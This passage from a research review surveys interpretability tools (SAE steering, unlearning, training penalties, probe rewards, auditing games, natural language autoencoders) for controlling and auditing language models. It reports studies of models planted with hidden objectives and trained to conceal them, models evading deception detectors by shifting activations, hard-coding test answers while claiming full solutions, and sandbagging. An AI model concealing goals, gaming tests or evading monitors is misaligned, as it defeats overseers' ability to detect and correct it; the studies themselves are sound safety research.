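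Later work got better results by computing directions from labelled examples. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of the BBQ test to make eight steering vectors, one for each type of bias. They tuned each vector on BBQ. The vectors improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, and did better than prompting on all three. The smaller gains on the other tests suggest that part of the improvement was specific to BBQ. Steering can therefore compete with prompting on bias, but these experiments do not show that it needs SAE features.

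### Dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to answer a question still has the knowledge to answer it, and a jailbreak may extract it. Unlearning methods try to make that knowledge unavailable. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested SAE features on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

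One feature in this model fired on text about natural selection and adaptation, including the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Clamping it to −5 also had little effect. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave one of the wrong answers a probability above 99%. Scores on unrelated subjects did not fall until the clamp went below −30.

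The model became confident in a wrong answer, whereas a model that had simply lost the knowledge would probably have guessed. The effect also depended on the order of the options. The clamp made the model answer this question wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders, and across features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10 or more features at once in Gemma 2 2B. They compared the result with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text. The clamps suppressed as many correct answers as RMU did but caused more errors on unrelated questions.

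To test whether the features' directions mattered, the researchers pushed along a random feature's direction, instead of the chosen feature's own, whenever the chosen feature fired. In Gemma 2 2B, random directions suppressed the answers much less effectively. In the older Gemma 2B they worked just as well, so the chosen features in that model served mainly to detect relevant text, and almost any large push could spoil the answer.

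Later methods do more with detection. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate that decides whether to intervene on a text at all. For a text x, it computes

ρ(x) = tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires / all tokens

If ρ(x) is above a threshold, the method clamps all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The researchers set the threshold so that only 5% of ordinary texts exceeded it. The table shows how many questions Gemma 2 2B still answered correctly, out of those it had originally answered correctly in every order.

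| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell's clamping method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Gated clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% |

This is the strongest result for SAE features among these trials, because they beat an established fine-tuning method with almost no measured loss of performance on unrelated questions. But those questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which a gate can easily distinguish from hazardous biology. They provide little evidence about whether the model could still help a student with ordinary virology or genetics.

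Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable trade-off with a different gate in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. When any of ten hazard-related features fired above a threshold, their method clamped a separate feature, labelled as refusal, to −500. Accuracy on all WMDP-Bio questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU caused no loss.

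Gating can also help with other hazardous subjects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting activations in Zephyr-7B, another open model, reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the model's general knowledge score fell by less than one point.

A gated method can only be as reliable as its detector. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts, probes on SAE features handled unfamiliar jailbreaks worse than linear probes did, which is a reason for caution. Khoriaty and colleagues tried one automated attack on their method and on RMU. It failed against both, but they think it was too weak to show that either is robust. These activation edits leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edits.

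### Errors in medical triage

A mistake seems easier to correct if the model already represents the right answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage, where a model has to recognise which patient messages need urgent action. They used 400 cases, of which 144 were hazardous and 256 harmless. Doctors wrote half of them, and the rest were real patient messages with identifying details removed.

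Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a concept-bottleneck model. It passes information through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, which people can set by hand.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
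| Hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| SAE features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the cases written by doctors. The researchers got the best result from the hazard concepts by turning them off, which is hard to explain if those concepts normally help the model notice hazards. Steerling-8B originally flagged about 36% of the hazards in these cases. If it had answered again at random, flagging hazards at the same rate, it would have corrected about 36% of its misses and lost about 64% of its correct detections. The random concepts came close to these figures, so the edits may have done little more than change answers at random.

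The SAE had 3,695 features whose activity was significantly associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues clamped the top 20 to their average value on hazards the model had detected, and then to twice that value. Neither edit changed any classifications. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but they did not test this.

The edit may have been too weak, since it changed only 20 features by ordinary amounts when an average of 1,455 were active per token. Steering Claude 3 Sonnet usually required larger changes. The triage SAE was also trained on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases. The result is good evidence that a feature's association with hazards doesn't make it useful for correcting errors, but weak evidence about what a better SAE could do.

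The truthfulness vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on hazards it detected and on hazards it missed. At its highest strength, the vector produced a net gain of 15 detections. The researchers computed and tested it on the same hazards, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases. They also reported gains and losses only for hazardous cases, so, as with refusal steering, the vector may have made the model more likely to raise an alarm whether or not there was a hazard.

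The gap between what Qwen represents and what it outputs is also probably smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, so a classifier that detected only whether a doctor wrote a case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but some of its success may have come from detecting writing style.

The 45.1% detection rate also depended on a keyword list that missed recommendations such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list raised the rate to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent misses may have been scoring errors. This weakens Basu and colleagues' suggestion that steering has a fundamental limit. Their proposal to use the probe as a separate alarm and send doubtful cases to a person is more practical, since it doesn't require the model to correct itself. The probe would first need testing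 on hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

### How models compensate

Although the triage study didn't test for compensation, other experiments have found it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, and another attention layer then contributed more to the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar case in a circuit that chooses which of two names should complete a sentence. When researchers ablated the attention heads that normally promote the correct name, a backup head partly replaced them and the heads that normally suppress that name became weaker.

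In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how several models compensate for ablated components across a wide range of text. Compensation was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between attention heads. An ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before later layers use it. Suppose two components add vectors of lengths 3 and 4, at right angles to each other. Their sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the second component contributes 4/5, or 0.8. Removing the first component leaves a total length of 4, so the second then contributes 4/4, or 1. Its contribution has grown by a quarter even though its output is the same.

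The apparent amount of compensation can also depend on the ablation method. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each ablation as a perturbation of a certain size. Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are different perturbations, so they may affect later layers differently.

These experiments mostly removed attention layers or heads, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same effect occurs with features. But a model can also recover from feature steering while it is writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to push models off the subject of a question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly corrected itself, writing something like "wait, that's not right" and returning to the subject while the steering was still on. Smaller models did so less often.

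The researchers found 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic text. Setting them to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts at an answer by 25%, so they contribute to recovery, but most repeated attempts happened without them. This resistance could protect a model from someone trying to manipulate its activations, but it could also undo steering that a developer added for safety, because the model can't distinguish the two.

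### Influence and necessity

A feature influences a behaviour if changing the feature can change the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour can't occur without it.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 1, where a and b are the strengths of two features. On one harmful prompt, both are 2. Ablating the first feature sets a to 0 and leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. Clamping a to −2 brings the total to 0, and the model complies. On a harmless prompt where both are 0, clamping a to 2 makes the model refuse. The first feature can therefore cause or prevent a refusal without being necessary for one. On another harmful prompt, where b is 4, the model refuses even with a clamped to −2.

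The natural selection feature in Gemma 2B behaved like the first feature in this example. The model could answer the question about bats without it, but setting the feature to a large negative value led to a wrong answer. The opening-word feature in Qwen3-1.7B could start a refusal, but forcing the model to output the same words could also start one.

Ablation is a better test of necessity, but its results can mislead whether or not the behaviour changes. If it doesn't change, the feature may have no role, another part of the model may have compensated, or the reconstruction error may still contain some of the concept. If the behaviour disappears, the feature may be necessary only on the prompts tested. A group of features can also be necessary when no single member is, so researchers need to ablate likely substitutes together. They also need to compare the result with the effect of removing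 other features of similar strength.

The difference matters most when a developer wants to prevent a behaviour. Adjusting one influential feature may be enough to make a model refuse more often, but ensuring that it never gives dangerous instructions requires blocking every route to them, including any that the model uses only when the usual one is unavailable. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) showed that behaviour suppressed by clamping SAE features can return while the features are still clamped.

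## Experiments that use features during training

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a developer has to repeat the intervention, and accept its side effects, every time the model runs. The developer can instead use internal directions during training to shape what the model learns. If the model never learns the unwanted behaviour, the developer can run it without any intervention.

Most experiments that use features during training try to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can cause. In GPT-4o, the fine-tuning causes it partly through the toxic persona feature. A successful method must suppress the misbehaviour while still letting the model learn the rest of what the training data teaches, because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also suppress the misbehaviour.

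### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations change. An SAE can split this change into candidate directions, and so can principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the change varies most. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and picks out the unwanted concepts. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, this time removing the chosen directions from the residual stream at every step:

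h → h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions. With a single direction q, the result is h − (q·h)q, which has no component along q. Increasing h's component along q can't reduce the training error, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested CAFT on nine datasets with models from five families. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted habit together, such as answering in French and recommending dangerous stunts. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two than inoculation prompting, in which the model is told to show the unwanted trait during training and the instruction is dropped afterwards. Inoculation prompting also needs no access to activations. The averages were uncertain, however, and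 the team tested CAFT only with directions found by principal components, not with the SAE version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports only a modest benefit from CAFT on a different problem, the shift in activations that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind.

Removing directions during fine-tuning can stop a model from learning the narrow behaviour it is trained on, as well as preventing broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied a similar projection to Qwen2.5-14B, but took the directions from a contrast between two prompts instead of from an SAE. The model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, and Nadaf kept the main directions of difference. Removing them during fine-tuning cut broad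 misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. Applying the projection only to the weight updates had no effect, so the method seems to work by stopping the model from using those directions while it computes.

### Penalising SAE features

The best result for SAE features in training comes from a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and an existing SAE on its 20th layer. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice and shortlisted the features whose activity had changed most. From these they kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model with the loss

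L = L_task + λ Σ ReLU(z_i − z_i⁰)²

where z_i⁰ is the feature's value in a frozen copy of the original model. A feature at 0.5 in the frozen copy and 0.8 in the new model adds 0.09 to the sum, while one that has fallen to 0.3 adds nothing. For features that misalignment lowers, the penalty works the other way round.

Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The same 20 features worked for all six kinds, although the researchers had found them using only the financial advice data. At similar task performance, the method prevented more misalignment than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty, which discourages any change in the model's output probabilities. Penalising random features didn't help, and choosing features only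 by how much their activity had changed helped less. The method therefore depends on testing what features do, and doesn't need accurate labels.

These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the 20th, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. A new search found other features in the 20th layer that could steer the model towards or away from misbehaviour, and penalising them as well kept misalignment lower. The model had probably learned to misbehave through features other than the 20 penalised at first.

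Fine-tuning may also have changed what the original features detect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is less likely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), SAE features changed sharply during fine-tuning while the raw activations barely changed. In one task, the activations at layer 7 kept a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals.

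### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of CAFT. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of a persona vector to the residual stream, then stops when training ends. A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, computed without an SAE from answers the model gives when prompted to show the trait or its opposite.

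Suppose the model's activation along the vector starts at 0, and the training data fits best when it is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce an activation of 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the finished model stays at 0. If the developer adds 5, training changes the weights until they produce −2, and the finished model shows less of the trait than the original.

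*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this account in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a vector for "evil" reversed the training signal along that direction, so the signal weakened the trait instead of strengthening it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method still gave some protection when the researchers removed that part of the signal. The vector also worked on a model that was already evil. After further training on evil data, the model scored 61 points lower on a 100-point scale with the vector than without it. Inoculation with a set of three prompts made a difference of less than one point.

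On a model without the trait, the two methods were about equally selective. Grant and colleagues trained the model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit it should still learn. At settings where the model learned the capitals about half as well as usual, the vector cut the evil score from 92 to 38 and inoculation prompting cut it to 32. Stronger settings of either method prevented nearly all the evil answers but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

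Preventative steering has a clearer advantage over steering the finished model. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Steering the finished model brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering kept hallucination at its original level with 79% accuracy on the new facts and no loss of general knowledge on MMLU.

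*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others that don't use interpretability. One of these mixes 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. The first three columns below are averages over four datasets of harmful code and advice, using Qwen2.5-7B. The narrow column measures harmful answers on the training subject, which the model was supposed to learn to give. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. That model scored 66.3% before training.

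| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 91.3% (random examples) |

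Preventative steering prevented more broad misalignment than the other methods and kept answers coherent, but it made the narrow task harder to learn. In the mathematics training, the model learned nothing, even with steering at a fifth of the strength. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, which the vector distorts. The vector did no such harm on ordinary fine-tuning tasks, including questions in Faroese. The selected examples gave the best overall balance and didn't use the model's internals. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include the selected-examples method in their comparison, so it's unclear whether penalising SAE features would work better.

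Persona vectors have off-target effects too. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% without the vector to 4.4% at the highest strength, while the hallucination score fell much less, to 77%. Much of the change in refusal may have reversed damage from the training data, which had made the models less likely to refuse. A sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the success rate on one test from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed throughout, so these usual checks would have missed the effect on refusal.

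### Rewarding what a probe reads

A probe's output can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, used this method to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. Despite the title, the reward comes from probes, not from an SAE. These probes are more complex than linear ones because they can combine information from many tokens.

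The researchers trained the probes on labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answers and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe rates a claim as likely false, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the response is readable and relevant, so Gemma can't earn it with nonsense that the probes score highly.

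The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. Inserting corrections into the answer made Gemma more careful in the text that followed, which accounted for about 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The trained model on its own hallucinated only 10% less. The original model hallucinated about 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, which means much of the reduction does not require reinforcement learning.

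Gemma lost little capability in training. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by about a point or less. It made almost as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become evasive. Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts, the probes got nearly 15 percentage points more corrections right. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The researchers did not report a model trained with Gemini's rewards, so this compares only price.

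### Training away the signal

Critics call training of this kind "the most forbidden technique". Their objection, as *Goodfire and training on interpretability* explains it, is that when a developer penalises whatever a detector picks up, the model learns to do the same thing in a form the detector misses. The behaviour remains, and the developer can no longer use the detector to find it. For the same reason, Amodei advised against training production models directly on interpretability tools.

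*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, shows that this can happen in a realistic task. The researchers used models that learned to write programs that pass tests by cheating. When trained against a deception detector, some models stayed honest, while others kept deceiving and evaded the detector by changing their activations or what they wrote. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), also from FAR.AI, reports that training with lie detectors reduced deception when the detector caught most lies, the training method didn't rely on fresh answers from the current model, and a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

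Even a very accurate probe can be a bad reward. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a linear probe that recognised correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a small Qwen model. Adding the probe to the reward made the model's performance collapse.

Defenders reply that the risk depends on how training uses the probe. If the probe's output is part of the loss, training can lower that output directly by turning the activation away from the probe's direction. If the output only sets a reward, training changes which answers the model tends to write. A commenter on the post *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, which rejects this defence, argues that such a reward favours actions that don't trigger the probe, but not activations that hide a given action from the probe.

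Activations can still change without any such pressure. In *The Probe Went Silent*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) points to a result from the FAR.AI coding task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty from the detector, reduced a deception probe's AUROC on other subjects from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than chance.

Goodfire avoided this problem in training by running its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's activations depend only on its input text, so Gemma could not evade the probes by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that the probes scored wrongly, as with any fixed grader. Gemini's checks showed that the corrections did improve during training, and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that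 longer training might teach a model to evade the probes.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's co-founder Tom McGrath says that training will get around any attempt to block what the loss rewards, so developers should make the behaviour they want easier to learn. Misalignment returned despite the penalty on SAE features, which supports his first claim. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that such methods could help safety and that only research can settle whether they should be used in frontier models. One commenter objected to helping frontier companies use them, arguing that interpretability should be kept for testing models and never used in training.

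The results of Goodfire's method are easier to check for hallucination because a web search can show whether the model makes fewer false claims, without relying on the probe. There may be no such outside check for deception, so a fall in the probe's readings could mean either that the model has become honest or that the probe has stopped detecting deception.

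## Audits of planted problems and frontier models

To score an audit for deception, researchers need to know what the model is hiding. They therefore train a model to have a secret fault and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The purpose of auditing, however, is to find faults that nobody planted. Audits of the models that companies release look for such faults, but their results are harder to judge because there is no list of known faults to check them against.

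### The auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, which was to exploit the errors of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

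Four attempts on one model are too few to give a success rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning methods also relied on access to the training data. It describes a later version of the game in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. This suggests that the SAE may have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents in the training data.

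Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reran the game with a newer agent that had an ordinary search tool for the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, often tried "reward model" or a similar query and found them almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training did worse, because they expected the fault to come from those stages and spent most of their effort there. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects the odd habits.

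On this evidence, plain search is a strong alternative to SAEs when the training data contains a document that points to the problem and the auditor is allowed to search that data. It would be less useful if the fault came from many harmless-looking examples, or if an outside auditor had the model but not its training data.

### AuditBench

A single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri's team built 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The tougher one, KTO, rewards evasive answers and also penalises confessions.

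The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the audited model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model writes a wide variety of openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text outside the usual chat format. With two similar tools, the agent succeeded 53.2% and 51.6% of the time.

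The five tools that use activations included SAEs and steering vectors. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty was the most harmful, with a success rate of 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

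SAEs did help in one case. A model in the easiest group argued against AI regulation whenever users discussed specific laws, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. When SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government guided the agent, it succeeded in 8 attempts, but with each of three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the broader problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator who uses it. In one case, a model would hard-code the answers to a programming problem's tests and present the result as a full solution. The SAE produced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for hard-coded answers. Someone who already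 knew about the hard-coding would have judged the feature highly informative, which is why a tool can do well when researchers test it without an agent.

A more capable agent might make better use of the same features. The benchmark may also overstate how well the tools work, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces in a model's activations. And since the scoring doesn't penalise the auditor for nine wrong guesses, it doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a problem in a model that has none. For a developer deciding whether to delay a release, that rate matters almost as much as the number of faults found.

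Conversation with a model is still not sufficient for auditing it. In an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri's team cites, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's newer reading tool does away with the fixed list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, takes in an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as R(z). Training makes this loss as small as possible:

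L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

An NLA reconstructs the activation from a piece of text, rather than from a few active features as an SAE does. The reconstructor learns by regression on the error, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions leading to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, because some runs without this step produced garbled descriptions even as the reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

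This loss doesn't reward a description for being true, just as an SAE's loss doesn't reward a feature for being readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

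A bigger problem is that NLAs generate false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included the name of a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the input text, but they have no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

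Interventions give a partial check. Before writing the second line of a rhyme about a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 had an activation that the NLA described as a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results:

v = R(edited z) − R(original z)

At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but the method gives no better control than features do.

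Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the auditing game, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative gain, but agents with an NLA still missed the planted objective in at least five out of six attempts.

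Several of the researchers' choices may have made the result look better than it would in a real audit. They trained the NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose, and an NLA at a later layer described some of the individual biases but not the idea behind them. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier scheme had undervalued.

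It is also unclear whether the verbalizer got this knowledge from the activations or from its own weights. It began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the invented documents, and it could have recalled this when an activation merely hinted at the subject. An auditor can use the clue either way, but the source matters to anyone who treats the description as a record of what the model was computing at that token. An SAE feature is a simpler function of the activation and leaves much less room for invented details.

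### The Jacobian lens

Another reading tool from Anthropic in 2026, the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, the method computes

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or any later one. The derivative is a grid of numbers that records how a small change in h would change h_final. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

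readout = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the weight matrix that scores each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens serve as the description.

Unlike an ordinary prediction of the next word, the lens averages effects over many contexts. If a push along some direction raises the score of "fake" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the average effect is zero, and the lens does not associate the direction with "fake". If the push raises the score by 3 in one context and by 1 in the other, the average is 2, and the lens does associate them. The lens therefore selects directions by their effect on the output, which is also how Arad's team found better features for steering. But an average does not show how much the effect varies between contexts, and most of the SAE features that Hoang's team tested had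 no single stable effect.

One way to check the lens is to use it on models with planted faults. In a model trained to exploit reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", and in a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These matches are encouraging, but they would be stronger evidence if the people reading its output had not known the faults, since someone who knows the fault can easily pick the relevant words out of a long list.

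As another check, the researchers trained the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts. Removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement, so the improvement depended at least partly on them.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic published the paper with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda, whose commentary reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant and useful for safety, but warns that it is easy to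 read too much into explanations made after the results are in.

### Diagnosis before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest success involved a known fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one of them, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

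This made the researchers suspect that some training examples were faulty, with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data. The case is convincing because they could confirm the explanation independently of the NLA, but it doesn't establish that the faulty examples were the only cause.

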